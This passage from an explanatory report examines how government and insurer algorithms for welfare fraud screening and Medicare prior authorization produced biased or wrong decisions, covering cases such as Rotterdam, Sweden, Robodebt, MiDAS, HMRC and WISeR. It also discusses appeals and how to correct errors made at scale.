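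Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, because errors were far more common in the training data than among new applicants. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias reversed. The pilot was small, so chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, women would have been about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

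It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the pilot only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

The city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers with biases of their own. Stopping was still reasonable because the model had failed at its main purpose, reducing investigations. However, the city has repeatedly postponed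 a promised report on human bias in the process.

The project's public record gives a less candid account than the audit. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists as advantages that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff.

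Outsiders know much of what they do about Smart Check because the city cooperated. It released the model and its documentation in response to a records request, but privacy law prevented it from handing over applicants' files. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, other agencies could use this method to allow outside audits without releasing anyone's file.

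### What outsiders could test in Rotterdam and Sweden

Lighthouse Reports spent almost two years trying to get comparable material from governments across Europe. Rotterdam eventually released its trained model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally left them in the code of a web page meant to contain only charts. The data contained no names or postal codes.

Rotterdam's welfare fraud model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city investigated the recipients with the highest scores, about 1,000 on average. Lighthouse Reports had a working model, so it could score the same data twice, once with everyone marked as a man and once with everyone marked as a woman, and compare the results. Marking people as women made them 1.25 times as likely to be in the high-risk group. Marking everyone as having poor rather than strong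 Dutch made them 2.2 times as likely to be in it.

This shows that the characteristics themselves affected the score. It can't show how often the model was wrong about each group, because the city withheld the investigation results. Some of the altered records also described unlikely people, such as a man over 60 with a small child. The city's code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed nobody had used it. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after finding bias it could not remove.

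In Sweden, the Social Insurance Agency refused for three years to give the journalists information about its model, even figures it had already published. The journalists then asked ISF, which supervises the agency, for the data behind a critical 2018 report, and ISF provided it. The data covered 6,129 parents whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were selected at random. Using the random group, the journalists could estimate error rates without seeing the model.

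Lighthouse Reports found that, among people whose applications were correct, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged. The ratio was 2.4 for people with a foreign background and more than 3 for people without a degree or with below-median income. The absolute risk was low because the model flagged only about five in every 1,000 applicants.

Flags were right more often for people with a foreign background than for other Swedes, so the agency could argue that at least part of the gap between these groups reflects a real difference in mistakes. It can't make that argument about women. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, and the model's flags were slightly less precise for them, so the model treated them worse by both measures.

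The agency later designed its own fairness test. A group passed if its share of the people flagged was between half and double its share of the random sample, and within 30 percentage points of it. Under this standard, the model could select nearly four times as many women as men. Only groups that failed went on to a second test. When the journalists applied both tests to the 2017 data, the model was acceptable by the agency's standard.

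Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, citing the journalists' work. The welfare agency stopped using the model that summer, and IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the welfare agency gave two reasons for stopping: it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and it had no plans to bring the model back because employers now report absences directly. Checking a parent's claim against her employer's record is fairer than scoring her by her resemblance to other people, provided the record is right.

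Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen (2026), examined seven agencies, including this one, and concluded that the state does not effectively counter ethnic discrimination in decisions about individuals. Agencies mostly react to incidents and do too little to identify risks beforehand.

### The British models for Universal Credit

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment, and since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports almost a million requests a year.

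The department tested the model for fairness in February 2024 and found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it analyzed: age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not test for race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. The Public Law Project obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. In it, the department concluded that there were no immediate concerns about discrimination because a person always makes the decision, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

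The published version is too heavily redacted for readers to check that conclusion. The department removed details such as which age groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged. Readers also need to know the size of any difference, because with hundreds of thousands of claims even a trivial one can be statistically significant. The department expected differences by age and disability because people in some of these groups receive higher payments. An auditor could test this explanation by comparing claimants who receive similar amounts. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project accused the department of a "hurt first, fix later" approach.

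The department has kept using the model, Trendall reported in April (*What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, 2026). The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and took no further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Its inquiry relied on other people's research and on assurances it sought from the department.

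In 2026 the department disclosed that it was testing a second use of machine learning, to choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports that claimants under review have 14 days to produce evidence that they are entitled to their benefit, sometimes including documents years old, and risk losing it if they don't. By March 2025 the scheme had reviewed more than a million claims, and the department aims to save £13.6 billion through it by March 2030, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

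The department defends the test by arguing that better selection would find more incorrect payments and that stopping overpayments early keeps claimants out of debt. A spokesperson told IBTimes UK that the reviews had already saved £1.7 billion and that staff would always decide the selected cases (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*). The department's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

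Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab replied that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreign nationals, and that a model trained on old records could repeat this. They also found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. The department had expected about 30%, according to CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. At 21%, a million reviews would put 790,000 people through the process without finding an error.

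That figure could count in the model's favor, because a more precise method would spare many of these people. But 21% may not be the rate of error among all claimants, since the department already uses data matching to choose some cases. To judge the test, the department should review three samples of claims side by side: some that the model selects, some that the existing method selects and some picked at random. It could then publish the precision and false positive rate for each group of claimants while keeping the selection criteria secret.

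### Whether a human decision cures unfair selection

Agencies in all three countries have defended their models by saying that people make the final decision. Anders Viseth, who oversees the Swedish agency's fraud algorithm, told Lighthouse Reports (2024) that being investigated is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator decides the outcome. But an investigation can delay parents' payments, and some parents could not pay for essentials.

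If the investigator is careful, a wrongly flagged claimant keeps the benefit that an automated suspension would have taken away. But she has still gone through weeks of worry, a delayed payment and a visit to her home. Even if the investigators in the two-group example cleared all 790 wrongly flagged claimants in group A and all 316 in group B, the false positive rates would remain 8.8% and 3.3%, because the errors and the resulting harm came from selecting these claimants for investigation.

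A reviewer can help more by checking the flag before anyone contacts the claimant. Amsterdam planned to have an enforcement employee first check whether a flagged application was worth investigating. If these employees dismissed half the wrong flags in each group, they would spare 553 people an investigation, but a claimant in group A whose claim was correct would still be 2.6 times as likely to be investigated as one in group B. To remove the gap, they would have to dismiss about 62% of the wrong flags in group A and none in group B.

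Even if investigators made no mistakes, their findings would also distort the data used to train the next version of the model. Group A has twice as many errors as group B, but investigators would find two and a half times as many (210 in group A and 84 in group B). A model trained on those totals would overstate the difference between the groups and could send even more of group A to investigation. To prevent this, the agency has to keep checking some randomly chosen claims each year and use the results to correct the training data.

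## Handling appeals and correcting errors made at scale

Audits and seeded cases find mistakes only if the agency looks for them, whereas an appeal lets the affected person report a mistake, often with evidence that nobody at the agency has seen. If the appeal succeeds, the agency corrects that case but may leave the same error in thousands of others, as agencies in Australia, the United States and the Netherlands did for years.

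### What an appeal has to provide

The person who hears the appeal needs to decide the case again, with new evidence and without being bound by the score or the first decision. An officer who checks only whether the caseworker followed the procedure will uphold a suspension even if it was based on a wrong wage record.

Where possible, payments should continue until the appeal is over, as *Goldberg* requires when a state moves to stop welfare. Otherwise a claimant without savings may agree to repay a debt she doesn't owe because fighting it would mean months without income. An insurer can likewise keep paying for a nursing home stay that has already begun, but patients still waiting to start treatment have no payments to continue, so they need a quick decision instead.

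The burden of proof has to be one the person can meet. An agency can reasonably expect a new claimant to show that she qualifies, using documents she can get. But if the agency says that she committed fraud or owes money from years ago, it should have to prove this, because she may not have the evidence to disprove it. For example, she may have no payslips from an employer that closed in 2019, and few people keep evidence that they did not take a flight.

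People also need a way to appeal that does not depend on the software used for the original decision. If a database contains the wrong income, querying it again will return the same wrong income. Someone who could not use the online form will have the same trouble with an online appeal, so she needs to be able to appeal by telephone, on paper or in person.

An appeal with all these features still corrects only one case at a time, and few people appeal.

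### Robodebt in Australia

Australia calculates many benefits from a person's fortnightly income, but its tax office holds a yearly figure. From 2015, under a scheme later known as Robodebt, the government divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. Her yearly income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

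| | Real earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |

A benefit recipient correctly received A$6,500, but the government tells her to repay A$5,850. Averaging income over the year would work for someone who earned the same amount all year. Many people on benefits have irregular work, so it failed for the people most likely to receive a letter.

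Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated income mismatches and could ask the employer when the person had actually worked. The scheme removed most of that work and told recipients to find old payslips or bank statements themselves. If they didn't, the scheme used their averaged income.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts to be calculated from averages. Recipients and community lawyers noticed the error soon after the letters went out. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings at the tribunal's next level, where decisions were published, and it kept sending letters. When Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, leaving little in dispute.

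In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded a second court case, brought by Deanna Amato. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. It refunded what it had collected, added A$112 million in a 2020 settlement, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

### Michigan's fraud system

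Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. Its MiDAS system, launched in October 2013, could spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. If she had truthfully reported no income for a week she didn't work, the software flagged the discrepancy as possible fraud.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not answer within ten days, the system found her guilty of fraud. The state demanded that she repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. She had 30 days to appeal, but many people first heard of the accusation when the state took their money.

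The state's later review covered 62,784 fraud findings. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had some involvement in the other 22,589, and 44% of those, about 10,000, were wrong. The cases staff worked on may have differed from the rest, so the difference in error rates does not measure how much staff involvement helped.

Claimants' lawyers saw the pattern in their clients' cases and sued in April 2015. Michigan ended fully automated findings that August. It refunded about $21 million. Claimants who also wanted compensation had to wait until 2022, when the state's Supreme Court allowed their case to proceed and Michigan settled it for $20 million.

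### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, most of the damage came from a rule that people applied. Parents had to prove they had paid the full cost of their childcare, including their own share. If a family received €10,000 towards a bill of €11,000 but could document only €800 of the remaining €1,000, the tax authority could demand the whole €10,000 back.

From 2013 the authority also used a model to choose which applications to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official examined the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official was not told the reason for a high score, so could not tell that nationality had contributed to it.

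Parents appealed, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A fresh review by an independent judge can't help much if the judge believes the law requires the result. The lawyer Eva González Pérez began challenging the authority's treatment of one group of parents in 2014. The National Ombudsman took up the cases of about 300 such families in 2017 and recommended compensation. Journalists and two members of parliament then brought the wider problem to public attention.

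The harsh recoveries had gone on for more than a decade. The government resigned over them in January 2021 and offered each affected family at least €30,000. Official estimates put the total cost of redress at more than €7 billion by 2024, partly because officials had to reconstruct families' losses many years later.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, and some don't tell HMRC they have left. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these parents using airline passenger records. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, matched the records against a list of claimants and returned the names of those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

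HMRC knew the travel records were unreliable, since they include people who booked a flight and never took it. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore searched payroll tax records for signs that a claimant still had a job in Britain. This check removed 12% of the matches. Of the 3,656 people HMRC then investigated, 61% were ineligible.

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, temporary staff replaced the experienced staff, who were not available. HMRC judged the payroll check too difficult for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process. It also sent claimants who had traveled to much of Europe a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The travel search now covered five years instead of one, which HMRC discovered only after the expansion had begun.

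HMRC suspended each claimant's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. In an internal document, it justified this partly as a way of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility", according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making and that staff made every suspension. Staff suspended payments 23,794 times without first checking the record most likely to show that the travel data were wrong.

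The error was easiest to see in Northern Ireland, where many people fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across the border. The Home Office had no record of their return. Of the 826 people investigated there, 744 (90%) were eligible. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, calls from claimants rose in early October, and a joint investigation by The Detail and The Guardian prompted an inquiry by members of parliament. HMRC had been monitoring total complaints about all its child benefit checks, and that total did not rise.

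The most widely reported figure for eligible claimants whose Child Benefit was frozen is too high. In January 2026 HMRC told Parliament that it had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants, or 71% (Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). It later found recording errors, including cases it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In a letter of 2 September, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), put the number of eligible claimants at about 14,400, or 61% of closed cases. About 9,300 were ineligible and 100 cases were still open.

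Neither total is exact. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of the 14,400 may not qualify. It also ended payments to people who never replied, so some of the 9,300 may be eligible. In the pilot, claimants overturned about 14% of the findings against them.

HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, less than three months after the expansion began. It ran a simpler payroll check on everyone whose payments it had suspended, and by mid-November this had automatically restored payments to 5,327 people. Running the check first would have prevented most of these suspensions, but about 9,000 other eligible people would still have lost their payments because HMRC suspended them before asking any questions.

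Since March 2026, HMRC has written to claimants first and suspended payments only if they don't reply within a month. Those claimants then have another month before HMRC makes a final decision. Almost half of the about 650 cases closed by late July involved ineligible claimants, so the checks still find ineligible claims when HMRC writes first.

Eligible claimants received their missing payments, but HMRC paid further compensation only to those who could show financial loss or distress. By April, 51 people had received a total of £3,200. HMRC cites these figures as a sign that the harm was limited, but they may also mean that few people knew they could ask for compensation or thought an average of £63 was worth the effort. HMRC estimates that the checks saved £60 million, but it had not yet calculated the cost of correcting the errors, which included answering many of the 22,500 calls from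 claimants.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults who have almost no income. Since 2022, people have had to apply online. Software compares each application with government databases, such as those for tax and unemployment insurance, and checks how much money has entered the applicant's bank account. Anyone who receives more than R624 in a month is refused.

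The bank check counts deposits regardless of their purpose. If a woman's brother sends her R700 to buy his daughter's school uniform, the software counts it as her income. She could appeal, but the regulations barred her from submitting new evidence, such as a message from her brother.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), decided in January, Judge Leonard Twala struck down both checks, as well as the ban on new evidence and the online-only rule. He found the databases out of date and called it "absurd" to expect applicants to correct the government's own records. He held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so gifts and one-off payments do not count. The government conceded during the case that its appeal process was too narrow, and the judge wrote that an appeal should be a complete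 rehearing.

He also concluded that officials had used these barriers to keep spending down. The government estimated that 18.3 million people might qualify but had budgeted for about 10.5 million.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. An appeal normally suspends the orders under challenge. The state's lawyers argued that replacing automated checks with human ones for some 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis", and that the changes could cost up to R139 billion a year. That estimate depends on how far the grant and the income limit rise, so it is not an argument against letting people submit evidence. One of the lawyers said that applicants wrongly excluded because of an outdated database could appeal and have their information corrected, but the ban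 on new evidence makes that hard.

The organizations that brought the case told the court that the databases wrongly exclude 33% of people and that 99% of appeals fail, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). These are one side's figures. If an appeal repeats the original checks, one would expect a 99% failure rate whether the first decisions were right or wrong.

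### New Zealand's proposal to automate benefit decisions

The opposition Green Party (2026) says New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill, which had its first reading in May 2026, would allow automated decisions on any benefit. The party wants more caseworkers instead. Its spokesperson, Ricardo Menéndez March, argues that a computer cannot judge what a family needs this week or whether the rules fit the family's situation, and he warns of another Robodebt.

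The first objection is strong where the law calls for judgment, as with emergency help for a family that can't buy food. It is weaker for a claim that meets a fixed income test, which software could approve in seconds. Parliament could limit the bill to approvals of that kind.

The comparison with Robodebt is only partly right. Australian law already let the government use computers to make benefit decisions, and the scheme was unlawful because an average did not prove what anyone had earned. A general power to automate would not make such a calculation lawful in New Zealand either, but it could make it easier to issue thousands of wrong decisions before a court rules them unlawful.

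New Zealanders can already ask a Benefits Review Committee, which includes a community member, to review a decision, and can then appeal to an independent authority. This process gives them a fresh review by people, but it would not find the same error in the cases of those who did not ask for a review.

### Correcting an error for everyone it affected

An organization that discovers a shared error has to go beyond the people who complained. The work has five steps.

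To detect repeated errors, staff should count the reasons appeals succeed and also track calls and complaints separately for each new system, since the problem did not show up in HMRC's overall complaint figures. When a tribunal rejects the method behind a decision, as Carney did, the agency should either appeal to a higher court or apply the ruling to every similar case.

The agency should halt new adverse decisions that rely on a check suspected of being faulty, and stop collecting debts that came from it. It can do this before it knows the full extent of the error. If the check turns out to be sound, the agency will have lost a few weeks of collections.

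An agency correcting an error at scale needs to find everyone affected, including people who paid without protest, people who have since left the benefit and the families of those who have died. This is much easier if the agency kept the data and the software version behind each decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions must review 200,000 cases over about two years to put things right for an estimated 26,000 carers whom it wrongly recorded as overpaid, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. That is nearly eight cases for each carer affected. The error came from flawed guidance to staff, so agencies may need to make mass corrections even when software isn't at fault.

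**The agency should reopen affected cases without waiting for appeals.** Software can do much of this if it is only allowed to decide in the person's favor. HMRC's payroll check worked this way and restored thousands of payments in about two weeks. The agency should also waive appeal deadlines, because people who missed them may have had no reason to suspect an error.

A refund should include interest, penalties and fees, and the agency should pay it without requiring an application. The agency also has to remove fraud markers and debts from any records it shared with others. Compensating people for further losses is harder. A flat sum, like the Dutch €30,000, reaches people sooner but overpays some families and falls far short for those who lost a home. Individual assessment is more accurate, but it makes people prove their losses to the organization that caused them. In September, the Public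 Accounts Committee's *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026) called for an independent body to run British compensation schemes, after 76% of respondents to the committee's survey described the claims process as distressing or retraumatizing.

Health insurers can follow the same steps, but money repairs less of the damage. Suppose the plan in the therapy example learns that its software omits falls from some summaries. It can search the original records of every patient whose sessions it cut, and refund those who paid for the sessions themselves. But four more sessions may no longer help a patient who went without them eight months ago. The plan would have to offer her a new examination and pay for whatever treatment she needs now.

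## A worked assessment of Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare, the government-run insurance for older and disabled Americans, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. Since January 2026 it has required approval for 13 services in six states, under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee surgery for arthritis and skin substitutes for wounds that don't heal. CMS announced the pilot in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) and plans to run it through 2031. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that CMS had planned to include 15 services but delayed two of them in April.

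Six technology companies review the requests, one in each state. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists them as Cohere Health (Texas), Genzeon (New Jersey), Humata Health (Oklahoma), Innovaccer (Ohio), Virtix Health (Washington) and Zyter (Arizona). A doctor can ask the company for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and then submit the claim. If she treats the patient first, Medicare holds the claim while the company reviews it, and she has 45 days to send the records.

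Much of what the public knows about how WISeR operates comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records in March. It published about 1,000 pages in September, which Cohen (2026) describes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, and more in October.

### Medicare's case for the programme

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they can earn money from treatment that patients don't need. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. Unnecessary operations can also injure patients.

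CMS has some evidence that prior authorization helps. Medicare already required it for a few hospital outpatient services, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment. Medicare's spending on five of these fell from $51 million in the second half of 2019 to $35 million in the same period of 2023, a decline CMS attributes partly to the requirement. An evaluation of a similar rule for routine ambulance trips found no harmful effect on emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

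The most striking rise in costs is for skin substitutes, where Medicare's average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures reported by Financial Express. In 2024, skin substitutes made up $10.3 billion of Medicare's $12.3 billion in nationwide spending on the services WISeR covers. But KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* points out that higher prices caused most of the growth, and prior authorization has no direct effect on prices. CMS has separately standardized what it pays for skin substitutes across the country. WISeR also covers them only in states that have a regional coverage rule for them in force. The case for the pilot therefore depends largely on the other services, which cost about $2 billion a year nationwide.

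### Who makes the decision

Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. CMS says licensed clinicians make all recommendations not to pay. This sounds like the design in which software can only approve a request or pass it to a person.

The detailed rules are looser. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025, last updated May 2026) requires a clinician to review the request and "confirm that it does not meet Medicare coverage criteria" before the company refuses it. A company could therefore let its software propose the refusal. The guide sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't require the clinician to form an opinion before seeing the software's recommendation.

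Medicare's regional contractors still formally pay or deny each claim, but they must follow the company's determination, so their denial adds no second review of medical need. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies, according to the text of its decision in congress.wiki's *Senate Floor* (2026).

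### What patients and doctors can see

CMS chose only services with published coverage criteria, and each company must make them easy to find on its website. A letter refusing a request must give a detailed explanation, and the patient receives a copy. The letter must also tell the doctor how to resubmit the request and how to discuss it with a clinician at the company. These are good rules because they let a doctor compare the stated reason with the criteria and the patient's record.

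The CMS guide's list of required contents doesn't include what the software did, who reviewed the request or which records the reviewer read. Doctors receive the decision on each request but no other data about the pilot.

Some companies did not send the letters at first. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes warnings that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some 23 days old. CMS had learned that Zyter had not sent any letters to doctors or patients, and doctors complained that Virtix's letters were blank or incomplete. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and did not affect the clinical review. Even if that is true, a doctor who received no letter could not know that she needed to send a missing document.

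### What is known about the models

CMS asked applicants to describe their algorithms, their training data, and how they would check the software and manage the harmful effects of automation. The winning companies' applications are now public. They date from the summer of 2025, before any company had reviewed a WISeR request, so they can show what the companies promised but not how well the software works on WISeR patients.

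EFF also asked for any tests of accuracy, bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model generates). EFF's list of the released files includes contracts, scoring rules and weekly status reports, but no such tests. CMS was still releasing records in September, so it may have tests that it has not made public.

In Ohio, the software was not ready when the pilot began. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would start with a version it had not fully tested and automatically approve every request until it had built the rest. It blamed changing requirements and a lack of time. According to EFF, an April status report still listed unfinished features. Automatic approval protected patients from wrongful refusals, but Ohio's early results therefore provide little evidence of how well AI reviews such requests.

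### How Medicare pays the companies

CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from refusals and nothing for approvals. The CMS guide sets that share at 25% for every service and location, before two adjustments, though news reports have put it at up to 20% or up to 25%. The 20% figure in EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) comes from a January news article, which may reflect payment terms from before CMS amended them in December.

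For a refusal in advance, the payment is:

average cost of the service × (1 − earlier denial rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

The earlier denial rate is the share of claims for that service that Medicare's contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because Medicare would have saved that money anyway. The quality multiplier depends on a score for matters such as accuracy and speed. Suppose a service costs Medicare $10,000 on average and the earlier denial rate was 3%:

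| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment for each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 100% | 100% | $2,425 |
| 60% to 84% | 95% | $2,304 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $2,183 |

A company that falls from the top band to the bottom loses a tenth of its payment, which it could recover by issuing about 11% more refusals that stand. CMS can also demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or expel the company. Those penalties are much more serious, but they apply only if CMS discovers the errors and decides to act.

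CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the terms discourage wrongful refusals. The company pays for every review, including unlimited resubmissions. It receives only one payment per patient for a given service however often it refuses, and none if it later approves the request or the doctor wins an appeal. These rules make it unprofitable to refuse a request that the doctor will keep pursuing, but if the doctor or patient gives up, the company keeps its payment even if the refusal was wrong. CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*.

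The plan to exempt reliable doctors creates another conflict. Under the guide, starting in July 2026, a doctor can skip the reviews if she submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and has 90% of them approved. The company earns nothing from an exempt doctor's requests, so it has a financial reason to keep her approval rate below 90%.

### Delays and refusals in the first three months

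Companies should normally answer within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient. The status reports show that they missed the three-day limit for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. Hanson reports that 16 hospitals surveyed by the Washington State Hospital Association in April were waiting four to eight weeks just for approval of procedures they had previously completed in about two weeks. Hospitals have a financial reason to complain, since they lose income when procedures are delayed, but the status reports support their complaint.

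CMS excluded services where delay would pose a substantial risk, but patients can still suffer while they wait for the services it included. On a feedback form about Innovaccer, one respondent described three patients crying at the bedside while they waited for a decision on a procedure for spinal fractures. Another respondent had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that Medicare's system assigns to each request. The responses date from March, and if Innovaccer was still approving every request then, these patients were waiting for paperwork on requests it did not intend to refuse.

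Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. CMS wrote to Virtix in March about denial patterns that raised questions. But the total doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, some requests probably lacked documents, and a company may have refused the same request more than once.

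The approval figures from Texas are harder to interpret. According to the EFF complaint, which cites the Washington Post, officials said that 62% of requests were approved initially and 84% "once a human reviews them". This could mean at least three things:

| Meaning of the 84% | Result for every 100 requests |
|---|---|
| Share of all requests approved after clinicians review those that the software did not approve | Software approves 62. Clinicians approve 22 and refuse 16. |
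| Share approved among only the requests that reach a clinician | Software approves 62. Clinicians approve 32 and refuse 6. |
| Share of all requests approved after doctors resubmit those the company refused | The company refuses 38 at first and later approves 22 of them. |

Neither the CMS guide nor EFF's account of the records shows which reading is right. EFF concludes in its complaint that the AI appears to deny care at high rates, but under the first two readings the software denied nothing and only passed requests to clinicians. EFF also compares Texas with Medicare Advantage, where insurers approve more than 92% of requests. The comparison is weak because those insurers require approval for many services that nobody suspects are overused. Nonalgorithmic wrote that the lawsuit revealed how often clinicians disagreed with the AI, but EFF's accounts of the records do not include that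 rate.

### What CMS measures and what an appeal requires

CMS collects data on each company's approvals, refusals and response times, and on the results of resubmissions and appeals. It also plans to audit decisions against the coverage criteria, survey doctors and patients, and track later effects such as more surgery, new painkiller prescriptions, emergency visits and deaths. This would be a good basis for judging the pilot if CMS published the results. The plan in the CMS request for applications mentions neither override rates nor seeded cases, so it may not show whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

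Appeal figures will be a poor measure of accuracy because a patient cannot appeal a refusal issued before treatment. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition. But to reach Medicare's formal appeals process, the doctor has to provide the treatment, submit the claim and wait for Medicare to deny it. The doctor must also warn the patient in writing before treatment that Medicare may not pay, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A patient who can't risk a bill for an implanted nerve stimulator will probably never reach an appeal.

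Resubmission can correct a mistake, but it takes time. Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington State, could not walk because of back pain when his doctor requested a steroid injection. Virtix refused the request after three weeks, and approval took another four weeks, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports. Under the payment rules, Virtix should earn nothing from that refusal, but Edgerly still waited seven weeks.

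### The fall in use of the targeted services

The best evidence on WISeR's effects so far is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the medical journal JAMA in October. They used a database of more than 310 million patient records to compare the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before (2024 and 2025) and after (January to June 2026) the launch. For example, if use of a service fell by 5% elsewhere and by 20% in the WISeR states, they would attribute a fall of about 15 percentage points to the pilot.

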